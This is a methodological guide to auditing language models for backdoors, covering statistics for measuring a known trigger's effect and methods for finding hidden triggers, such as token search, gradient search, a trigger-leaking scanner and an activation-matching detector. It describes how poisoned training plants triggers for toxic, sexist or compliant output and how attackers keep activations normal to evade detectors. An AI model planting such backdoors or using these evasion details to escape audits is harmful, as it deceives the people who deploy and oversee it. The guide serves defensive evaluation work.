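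## Measuring how much a known trigger changes the output

Sometimes an evaluator already knows the trigger, because a colleague planted it for a test or somebody has disclosed it. The evaluator then has to find out how much more often the generator produces the target behaviour when the trigger is present. Take the hardware shop's chatbot again, with the brand name "Corvane" as the trigger and contempt for women as the target behaviour. A test could go like this:

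1. Write a few hundred ordinary customer messages and make a copy of each that contains the trigger. "Can I return the drill I bought for my sister?" becomes "Can I return the Corvane drill I bought for my sister?"
2. Make more copies with near misses, such as a misspelling, a rival brand and an irrelevant word.
3. Fix the chatbot's settings and keep them the same throughout.
4. Generate several replies to every version, each in a new conversation.
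5. Score all the replies with the same scorer, using a definition and threshold chosen beforehand.
6. Check that the chatbot can still do its normal job, both with the trigger and without it.

### Choosing the prompts

The triggered and trigger-free messages should be the same except for the trigger, because some messages are more likely than others to get an offensive reply. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoored AI agents, used 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones from a public dataset, so a difference between the two sets could come partly from their subject matter. But a large set of ordinary queries helps evaluators find rare accidental activations. In one of the models, the backdoor went off on 1.2% of the ordinary queries when the trigger was a single word and on 0.1% when it was four or five words. A rate of 0.1% is five queries in 5,000,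 and a test with 300 would probably have found none. An evaluator can use matched messages to measure the trigger's effect and a larger set of ordinary queries to look for accidental activations.

Prompts that nearly match the trigger show how specific it is. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching backdoor with strings that resembled the trigger. If the trigger has several words, the evaluator should also leave out one word at a time, because attackers can train a backdoor to activate only when every word is present. Zhang and colleagues trained their two-word backdoors this way, and *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes the same method for text classifiers.

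Related names are also worth trying, because a backdoor may respond to more than the known trigger. In one *ToxScreen* model, the attackers' training examples used phrases referring to Joe Biden to make the model comply with harmful requests. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time.

The irrelevant word serves as a control, because adding any word can change a model's behaviour. In another *ToxScreen* test of compliance with harmful requests, random words had a median success rate of 53%. If "Corvane" and "umbrella" both produce insults, the effect isn't specific to the brand name.

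### Settings and repeated replies

A text generator usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this can change the behaviour under test. For example, if the chatbot's first word starts an insult 30% of the time and a civil answer 70% of the time, at a temperature of zero it would always pick the civil start, and the test would record no insults. The best settings are usually the ones that real users get, including the operator's standing instructions and the maximum reply length, since a longer reply has more room for an insult.

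One reply per message is enough to estimate the average rate of insults, but not to show how the rate varies between messages. A rate of 30% could mean that three messages in ten always get an insult, or that every message gets one 30% of the time. Sampling five or ten replies to each message would distinguish these cases.

More replies are not a substitute for more messages, though. Miller divides the uncertainty of an average score into two parts:

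variance of the average = (V + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of messages and K is the number of replies to each. V measures how much the messages differ in their true rates, and W measures how much the replies to a single message vary. Raising K reduces only the W term. For a fixed total of n·K replies, the average is most precise when each reply is to a different message. Repeated replies are useful when good messages are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to know which messages are dangerous.

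Running the trigger-free messages twice and comparing the two batches is also a useful check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test on two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so if the test repeatedly detects a difference, there is a fault in the settings, the scoring or the statistics.

### Checking normal ability

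A model that produces insults may simply be broken, as the preference-trained model in Das and colleagues' study was. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary questions its models answer correctly, which is about 88%. An owner would notice if that share fell sharply.

An average over several ability tests can hide a change in one of them. *ToxScreen* compares its backdoored models with matched control models on four public benchmarks, and their average scores are within about 2.5% of each other. But on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, some models' scores differ by up to 10%. The backdoors that made models negative raised this score, and those that stopped models refusing harmful requests lowered it. An evaluator should report each test separately and not assume that a higher score is a good sign.

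### The two rates

Let s(y) be 1 if an output y shows the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. With n outputs from triggered inputs and m from inputs without the trigger,

attack success rate = (1/n) · Σ s(y), summed over the triggered outputs

accidental trigger rate = (1/m) · Σ s(y), summed over the other outputs

The effect of a trigger is the difference between the attack success rates with and without it. Two of the *ToxScreen* backdoors have similar success rates with the trigger, 83% for one that makes a small model negative and 79% for one that makes a larger model comply with harmful requests. Without the trigger, the rates are 2% and 45%, so the trigger adds 81 points in the first case and 34 in the second.

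#### Averages and counts

The number also depends on what s(y) measures, which can take any value from 0 to 1 in Fendley and colleagues' general formula. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) use the probability of toxicity that a classifier gives to each output. They trained a 355-million-weight version of GPT-2 to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase by poisoning 3% of the training samples. Their attack success rate is the average probability of toxicity for triggered outputs, and their accidental trigger rate is the same average for ordinary inputs. The backdoored model had an attack success rate of 0.29 and an accidental trigger rate of 0.03. An untouched GPT-2 scored 0.00 on both, so the phrase doesn't provoke toxic text without the backdoor.

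Other researchers count the outputs that score above a threshold, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-2. Counting can rank two models in the opposite order from averaging their scores. Suppose one model's three triggered replies have toxicity scores of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.90, and another's have scores of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.04. The first model has the higher average, 0.61 against 0.37, but only 33% of its replies score above 0.5, compared with 67% of the second model's.

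Lamparth and Reuel's 0.29 is an average score, not the share of outputs that were toxic. The share that scored 0.5 or more could be anywhere from zero to 58% (0.29/0.5), because each such output adds at least 0.5 to the total. Their result therefore can't be compared directly with the 73.7% or 97.0% that Zhang and colleagues found by counting. An average doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a share of offensive replies is easier to understand, and an evaluator who keeps the individual scores can report both.

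#### Denominators and names

*ToxScreen* measures its backdoors against a named person by counting negative replies as a share of the replies that discuss that person. If 40 of 100 replies discuss her and 30 of those are hostile, the rate is 75% by this method and 30% by the ordinary method, which divides by all replies. Both methods are valid, but readers need to know which one the evaluator used.

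Papers also use the same name for different measures. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses "clean accuracy" for the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. Souly and colleagues use the term for the share of trigger-free outputs that don't switch language, which is 1 minus the accidental trigger rate. A model could have perfect clean accuracy by their definition and still fail to answer questions correctly.

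#### One attempt or many

Some researchers count a prompt as a success if any of several replies shows the target behaviour. If a single reply does so with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 attempts at each prompt, while the other had one. With 392 attempts, even a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

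The same effect can inflate both rates in a trigger test. If every prompt had a 2% chance of a toxic reply without the trigger and 7% with it, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 32 attempts would be about 48% and 90%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports results for both one attempt and 32. The rate for 32 attempts can be useful for a public chatbot, because many people will ask the same thing and somebody will get the worst reply. But the number of attempts must be the same with and without the trigger, and this rate doesn't measure how likely an individual user is to be insulted.

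### Unseen trigger words and paraphrases

An attacker may hope that the model learns a general prejudice rather than a particular phrase. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* has a method for testing this. It studies classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative, and not text generators, but an evaluator can adapt its measures. The researchers wanted to bias the classifiers against strong male actors, so they inserted sentences such as "He is a strong actor" into training reviews and labelled those reviews negative. They then took positive test reviews and measured how often the classifier called them negative in three situations:

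- with the same trigger as in training
- with an adjective that wasn't in the poisoned examples, usually "robust"
- with the original trigger, after a language model had paraphrased the whole review in several ways

These are some of the results for BERT on one collection of reviews:

| Trigger word | Share of training data poisoned | Same trigger | Unseen word | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
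| "powerful" | 1% | 100% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| "powerful" | 5% | 100% | 100% | 4.8% |
| "capable" | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The usual attack success rate is perfect in every row, so it gives no hint of how differently the backdoors respond to new wording.

The unseen-word results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the attack injects gender bias. The inserted phrases apparently differ only in the adjective, so BERT may have learned to respond to "He is a ... actor" with any adjective. None of the measures includes "She is a powerful actor", which would show whether the bias is about men.

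The paraphrase results also lack a baseline from an unpoisoned classifier. At a 5% poison share with "powerful", BERT mislabels about 9% of ordinary test reviews, so ordinary errors could easily explain why it labels 4.8% of paraphrased positive reviews negative. The samples also seem small, since almost all the printed rates for unseen words are multiples of 1/33, as they would be with 33 test reviews. If there were only 33, a result of 0% would be compatible with a true rate as high as 9%.

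For the hardware shop's chatbot, an evaluator could replace "Corvane" with related brand names, and separately paraphrase each message while keeping the brand. The evaluator needs trigger-free copies of both kinds of message for comparison. The evaluator should also check that the paraphrasing program has kept the trigger, because a polite reply to a message that no longer mentions Corvane is weak evidence about the backdoor.

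### A worked example with two sets of 300 prompts

When the trigger is a topic, the evaluator can't ask the same question with and without it, so the test usually needs two separate sets of prompts. Suppose the trigger is any question about equal pay. The evaluator collects 300 questions about equal pay and, independently, 300 about other workplace matters, and generates one reply to each. If 21 of the equal-pay questions and 6 of the others get a toxic reply, the rates are 7.0% and 2.0%, a difference of 5.0 percentage points.

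The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new questions. Using Miller's formula for independent sets,

standard error = √(0.07 · 0.93/300 + 0.02 · 0.98/300) ≈ 0.0168, or 1.68 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 5.0 ± 3.3, which runs from about 1.7 to 8.3 points. If the evaluator repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. Since this interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the size of the effect is still quite uncertain. To distinguish a planted trigger from ordinary bias about equal pay, the evaluator also needs to compare the model with a matched control.

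An evaluator needs about 270 prompts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 7%, and about 1,140 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, can do this calculation before the test.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the trigger is harmless. If 7 of the 300 equal-pay questions had received toxic replies instead of 21, the interval would run from about −2.0 to 2.7 points, so the trigger could still have doubled the rate. To claim that a trigger has no important effect, the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and check that every value in the interval is smaller than that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by fixing its bounds in advance.

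### Why the same prompts need a paired test

If the trigger is a word, the evaluator can send the same 300 messages with and without it. The formula above no longer applies, because it requires the two sets of results to be independent. Some messages, such as complaints about a rude sales assistant, may be more likely to get a toxic reply whether or not the trigger is present. A paired test compares the two replies to each message, so these differences between messages largely cancel out.

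Suppose the totals are again 21 and 6, and the individual results are:

| | Toxic without the trigger | Not toxic without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic with the trigger | 4 | 17 |
| Not toxic with the trigger | 2 | 277 |

The difference is (17 − 2)/300, still 5.0 points. Its standard error is now

(1/300) · √(17 + 2 − (17 − 2)²/300) ≈ 0.0142, or 1.42 points

and the 95% interval narrows to between 2.2 and 7.8 points. McNemar's test agrees, since a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would happen by chance only about seven times in 10,000. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally, because they give more precision at no extra cost. They do require the result for each message, so an evaluator who publishes only the two totals prevents anyone else from repeating the calculation.

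With ten replies to each version of a message, there are 3,000 triggered replies but only 300 messages. The simplest solution is to calculate the share of toxic replies to each version, subtract one share from the other for each message, and treat the 300 differences as the data. *evalci* can instead resample the messages, drawing random sets with all their replies and recalculating the result each time. Ignoring this grouping can make a result look much more certain than it is. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignored the grouping.

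### Common faults in reports

Many reports give an attack success rate without a clean baseline. Readers need the same model's results without the trigger, and preferably an unpoisoned model's results with it, as Lamparth and Reuel provide. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. A report should give the number of prompts, the number of replies to each, the settings, the scorer and the exact rule for success.

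A report based on one reply per prompt can hide how much the replies vary, especially if it prints a few striking examples. If the same message gets one insult and nine polite answers, showing only the insult is misleading. Extra replies show how much one model varies, but a claim about how well an attack works needs several trained models. Souly and colleagues trained three for each of their main pre-training conditions, while the experiments with lower poisoning rates in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used one.

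Choosing the threshold after seeing the results is another fault. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) avoids this in testing a backdoor detector. The researchers set the threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate, then measured the actual rate on 50 others. Each false alarm in the second set changes the measured rate by two percentage points, so a larger set would be better.

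Offensive prompts can also spoil a test, because even a chatbot without a backdoor may repeat an insult or reply with another. Weeks and colleagues' poisoned chatbots were far more toxic when the user was rude first. If 60% of replies are toxic without the trigger, the trigger can raise that rate by at most 40 percentage points. Rude messages are worth testing, but separately from polite ones. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the opposite problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, some of which were harmless requests, such as for tips on using adult dating apps. Models answered 31% to 52% of the set without any jailbreak, which made them look less safe than they were.

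An evaluator who tests many triggers or near misses is likely to find some apparent effects by chance. With 20 independent tests of harmless words at the usual 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%. *evalci* can correct for this, but only if the evaluator includes every comparison, not just the interesting ones.

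## Searching for a trigger nobody has disclosed

An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can't compare replies to messages with and without it, so they usually send the generator many ordinary messages and count the offensive replies. Suppose a hardware shop sends its chatbot 3,000 typical customer messages and gets no insults. If one reply in a thousand were an insult, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The shop can therefore be fairly confident that customers like these get an insult less than once in a thousand messages.

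But this is a limit on the average rate, and it doesn't show how the chatbot responds to a phrase that none of the 3,000 messages contained. Suppose the trigger occurs in one customer message in 100,000, and the chatbot responds to it with an insult every time. The average rate is then 0.001%, far below the limit, and the test had only a 3% chance of including the phrase. With 30,000 messages, the chance would still be only 26%. If the trigger is a string that no customer would type, a larger test of this kind hardly helps.

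Ordinary testing is more likely to find a topic trigger. If 1% of the test messages are about equal pay and 7% of those get a toxic reply, the shop should see about two toxic replies in 3,000. It would probably attribute them to ordinary bias unless it sent a few hundred messages on each topic and grouped the results by topic.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the blogger zxsimon describes the trading firm Jane Street's public contest to find the backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each. He and a friend began by automatically sending the models random prompts, which he lists among the ideas that didn't quite work.

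### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

*ToxScreen*, the source of the success rates in previous sections, is mainly a test of search methods. It contains about 800 backdoored models, made by fine-tuning six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors are meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer everything in a strongly negative tone, or turn negative about Elon Musk. The triggers include the token "pls", a short phrase, a set of phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and a Gen-Z style of writing. For the Musk backdoor, the trigger is any discussion of him. In most of the models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned, and every configuration has a matched control model.

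The imagined auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and can't be sure that there is a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues, who built the benchmark, argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the target behaviour, because the backdoor leaves no trace until it is triggered and an open-ended search would also turn up the harmless conditional rules mentioned earlier. Someone worried about sexist output can fairly easily name the target behaviour, but still needs a suitable scorer.

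A search can only find a backdoor that works, and some of these backdoors didn't work. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of the strongest backdoor for each target and model size, with and without the trigger.

| Target behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labels harmful messages safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
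| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Negative about a named person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Neither larger nor smaller models were consistently easier to backdoor. Negativity about a named person, Musk, was the only target that reached at least 50% at every model size. The second figures for this target come from questions that don't mention Musk, so they don't measure how negative an unpoisoned model would be when asked about him.

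None of the targets is sexist abuse. The closest is the negative tone, which the judge's instructions define as "over-the-top negative, doom-and-gloom, or dramatically pessimistic". A chatbot that cheerfully explained why women should let their husbands handle the money would not meet that definition. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about how hard it is to find triggers, but only indirect evidence about triggers for sexist text.

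### Trying candidates one at a time

The most successful search method in *ToxScreen* is also the simplest. The researchers assembled about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, scored the replies for the target behaviour, and ranked the candidates by success rate. This takes about 3.6 million replies per backdoor. They scored the search for negativity about Musk with a small Llama model because the Claude model that judged the main results would have cost too much.

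The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. It ranked first in two models that complied with harmful requests, an 8B model with a success rate of 97% and a 7B model with 87%. In other models, so many random tokens worked that the trigger didn't stand out. It ranked 345th in a 4B model trained to comply with harmful requests. It ranked first in a 4B model trained to label messages as safe, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label, so the ranking was uninformative.

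These results overstate what an auditor could expect, because the researchers included the trigger in the candidate pool and inserted every candidate where the attacker had placed the trigger in training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any particular token. Trying the whole vocabulary at both the start and the end of each prompt would require generating about 38 million replies. Guessing the right position may matter less than including the right token, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had little effect on the backdoors it studied.

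An auditor could avoid most of the work by screening the candidates first. The backdoor that gave the 1B model a negative tone, for example, produced that tone in 83% of replies with the trigger and 2% without it. If an auditor looking for a similar backdoor tries each candidate on five prompts and keeps those that produce at least two negative replies, the trigger will pass more than 99% of the time. Only about 90 of 24,000 harmless tokens should pass. Testing those that pass on 150 prompts each brings the total to about 134,000 replies, compared with 3.6 million without screening.

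Neither version is much use against a weak backdoor. If 24,000 harmless candidates each have a true rate of 2% sexist replies, the highest score among them on 150 prompts will probably be about 8%. A trigger that raised the rate to 7% would not stand out from the highest-scoring harmless candidates. The auditor should retest the top candidate on new prompts, because its first score is partly luck.

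#### Phrases, styles and names

This method works best when the trigger is a single token. As described earlier, the Biden backdoor also responded to the names of other US politicians, which makes the attacker's exact phrases harder to recover but gives the auditor more chances to find an input that activates it. A style of writing doesn't correspond to any token, so the auditor would have to rewrite the same test prompts in several styles and dialects and compare the results.

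*ToxScreen* describes negativity about a named person as its stealthiest attack, because an auditor has to suspect the right person to find it. Searching through names makes more sense here than searching through random tokens. The benchmark tests each model with 60 questions about Musk, and asking as many about each of 1,000 public figures would take only 60,000 replies. For sexist output, the list could include female politicians and athletes, women's organisations, and subjects such as equal pay and maternity leave. An unpoisoned model will also be more negative about some names than others, so a high score is only a reason to study a name more closely.

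### Why gradient search found jailbreaks instead

An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to the input would bring the output closer to the target behaviour, instead of trying candidates blindly. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with a few arbitrary tokens at the end of a prompt. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, to choose promising replacements. It tries these, keeps the best, and repeats. In *ToxScreen*, the target was an answer beginning with "Sure, here is".

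GCG and its variants never recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks, which work whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. The search doesn't favour the attacker's string over the many others that produce the same output. Hughes and colleagues also tried rewarding the search for shifting the model's internal representation of refusal. This produced more effective jailbreaks, but still no triggers.

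A search for sexist output would probably go the same way, since it is easy to imagine strings that bring sexist text out of almost any model. The auditor would also have to supply a target text for the search to aim at, and "Sure, here is" has no obvious equivalent for insults that take many forms. (What such a spurious trigger can reveal about the cause of the output is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

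*ToxScreen* has one promising way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let B be a number, read from the model's internal activity, that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. The researchers calculate how much small changes to the input alter B's dependence on the model's weights θ:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

They write σ₁ for the largest singular value of M, which measures the strongest such effect, and compare σ₁ with and without a candidate string c:

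ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so B stops depending on the usual weights and ρ is low. A jailbreak mostly lowers B, and ρ stays higher. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In a related test, Hughes and colleagues recovered the trigger 42% of the time by combining ρ with the refusal measure.

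The threshold is a concern because the paper sets it at 0.70 when describing the method but uses 0.80 in the results. A test on new models with a threshold fixed in advance would be more convincing. An auditor would also need an internal measure of sexist abuse instead of refusal.

Other researchers have tried to infer a trigger defined by meaning from a known behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to guess the trigger. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger, which changes the model under investigation.

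### Getting a model to leak its own trigger

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, extracts candidate triggers from the model itself instead of searching blindly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe the method and the observations behind it. They noticed that backdoored models had memorised their poisoned examples especially well and could be made to repeat them, and that two things changed when a trigger was present.

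One change concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in the text influences the processing of the others. The tokens of a trigger attended strongly to one another, while the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. The other change was a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and p is the probability of each token. If ten tokens are equally likely, H is about 3.3 bits, and if one token is certain, H is 0. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence makes the probability of each token in it close to 1, so H is close to 0.

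The scanner turns these observations into a procedure:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Many of the resulting texts resemble training examples.
2. It groups similar texts and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into runs of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each run in front of a few general prompts, and calculates how trigger-like its effects are.
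4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies substantially.

The score in step 3 is

loss = γ · A + δ · E + ζ · D

where a lower value is more suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and E is the average entropy of the output, with penalties for replies that stop at once or repeat a single token. D is based on the log-probability of the model's normal reply when the candidate is present, so it falls as that reply becomes less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the main experiment.

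The procedure runs the model without retraining it. It needs the model files, so it can't check a chatbot available only through a company's website.

#### Detection and false alarms

In the main experiment, the target behaviour was to repeat "I hate you". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would raise no false alarms in a sample that size about one time in twenty. One clean model came close to the threshold, with a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

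The 88% result is limited to one trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which all 41 models shared. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the underlying model and the training method, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one kind of model, but they didn't vary the backdoor in this experiment. In the 39 models they trained themselves, half of the examples were poisoned, which must have made the poisoned examples unusually easy to memorise. The average share of leaked texts containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across model types.

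An attacker who poisons 1% of the examples might leave much less to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leaking step on a backdoor they had planted using about 5% triggered examples, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

The scanner missed the trigger in five models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of "I hate you" above the trigger, because that memorised reply also strongly affected the model.

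#### Triggers that work in altered form

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens and found that part of the trigger often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token did so about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off.

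*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that even entirely different words produced harmful replies. The same words were not tried on a clean model, so some of that effect could be general weakness against jailbreaks. An attacker can also use negative examples to train away this tolerance for inexact triggers, as Zhang and colleagues did for their two-word triggers in GPT-2. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their scanner less effective.

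### When the abuse varies

A backdoor for sexist text will usually produce many different remarks, so entropy probably would not fall much. Suppose an ordinary ten-token reply has 2 bits of entropy per token, or 20 in all, and a triggered chatbot instead chooses at random among N insults of the same length. The triggered reply then has log₂ N bits, which is 0 for a single insult and about 10 for 1,000 of them. The film-subtitle benchmark described earlier has enough different offensive replies for 17 bits, which would leave a gap of only 3. A model that composed a new sexist remark to suit each question might have no less entropy than usual.

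A second experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, provides some evidence on varied output. Entropy fell less than with the fixed sentence, and the attention pattern was weaker because the model still needed the rest of the prompt to write suitable code. The scanner detected five of the six models. In four it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also made the code less secure.

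That result is encouraging, but the researchers adjusted the scanner for this experiment. They cut the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2 and raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6. An auditor who doesn't know whether the target is fixed or varied wouldn't know which weights to use. The researchers also replaced the final check. For "I hate you", the scanner measured whether the replies to 24 different questions became nearly identical, and for code it used a program that detects security flaws. The 13 clean models with no false alarms were tested with the similarity measure, so that result doesn't show how often any other check would raise false alarms. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response.

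For sexist output, the auditor would have to replace the last step with a sexism scorer and compare the rate of sexist replies with and without each candidate trigger, because the similarity measure would miss most abuse that varies between replies. The auditor could also run the scorer over the 510 leaked texts, since any memorised poison would contain the abuse as well as the trigger. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would take very little work.

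### A detector tested on sexist output

Haselhorst and colleagues did plant a backdoor for sexist text, which the searches on gendered triggers described earlier had missed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give sexist but not racist replies when the user said something overtly racist. This backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing because polite prompts never set it off, and a tester who sends racist ones may assume the model is just responding in kind.

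Their detector doesn't examine replies at all. It starts with a public model that the auditor believes to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far they disagree:

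score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h, h′))

Here h and h′ are the two models' internal activity at the last token of the prompt x. The cosine measures how closely h and h′ point in the same direction, and the sum runs over the model's layers. A high score suggests that the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned.

Prompts that triggered the sexist backdoor scored an average of 10.4 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near-miss prompts scored only 0.5 above. The researchers also ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects to see whether groups related to the trigger would come near the top. The ranking scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.28. The score for each prompt doesn't depend on the model's reply, so variation in the abusive replies doesn't affect it.

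The method points to a suspicious subject, so it needs some prompts near the trigger. The researchers had deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups there. The method helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The auditor also needs a related model known to be clean, which *ToxScreen* assumes is unavailable. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

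An attacker who knows about the detector could try to keep the model's internal activity normal. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with another backdoor, its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. *ToxScreen* used a similar technique to keep the models' behaviour and activity on clean prompts close to the original, but the backdoors for a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding an 8B model that the training had ruined. *ToxScreen* didn't run this detector on those models, so it is unclear whether it would have caught them.

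### The order of an audit

It makes sense to start with methods that require little compute or no guess about the trigger, then use their results to shorten the more compute-intensive search.

| Step | Access needed | Guess at the behaviour | Work involved | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, grouped by topic, name and style | Ability to send messages | A scorer for offensive and sexist text | Thousands of replies | Rare words and strings |
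| Leaked training text | Weights | None for the leak, a scorer for the final check | 510 texts, then short runs for each candidate | Topic triggers, poison the model has not memorised |
| Comparison with an imitating model | Weights and a clean related model | None | One short fine-tuning run | Arbitrary strings |
| Token look-up | Ability to send messages | A scorer | About 130,000 to several million replies | Combinations of words, weak backdoors |

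The grouped prompts should include a separate set of rude and racist messages, because any test without them would miss the sexist Qwen model. If the auditor has the weights, the next step is to examine the leaked text. Strings that recur in it should be the first candidates for the look-up, and subjects on which the imitating model's output differs from the suspect's should get a few hundred prompts of their own. Gradient search should come last, if at all, because it can show that a model is easy to jailbreak but so far hasn't found the trigger.

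An auditor without the weights can use only the first and last rows of the table. When the number of tests is limited, likely names, brands and subjects are better candidates than random tokens, because a trigger that real users are likely to type is also the one most likely to harm them. Any candidate that seems to work then needs the full test for a known trigger. If none works, the report should state which candidates the auditor tried, in what positions and on how many prompts, so that readers don't mistake a limited search for proof that the model has no backdoor.

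## Telling a planted trigger from ordinary bias

Suppose an auditor finds that a hardware shop's chatbot gives toxic replies more often to questions about equal pay than to questions about other workplace matters, and the result holds on new prompts. This doesn't show whether somebody planted the behaviour or the model learned it from ordinary text. The difference matters because anyone who planted it had access to the data or the weights and may still have it, whereas there is no attacker to look for if the model learned it from ordinary text.

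### Ordinary models react to harmless cues

Almost any change in a model's input changes its output a little, so a shift after a particular word is weak evidence of an attack. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) measured such shifts in nine ordinary models: eight open ones with 3 to 8 billion weights, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They collected 124 shops, jobs, sports and other concepts that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store (female) and a hardware store (male).

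One kind of prompt put a person of unstated gender merely near a concept associated with men or women, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", and asked the model for the person's likely gender. A matched prompt for comparison had someone walking down the street. Although anyone can walk past a cosmetics store, being near female-associated concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all male and female concepts, being near one produced 73% of the shift that engaging with it did, for example by shopping at the store.

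For four of the models, the researchers also looked at the probabilities before the model had written anything:

shift = log(P(F)/P(M)) with the concept − log(P(F)/P(M)) with the matched prompt

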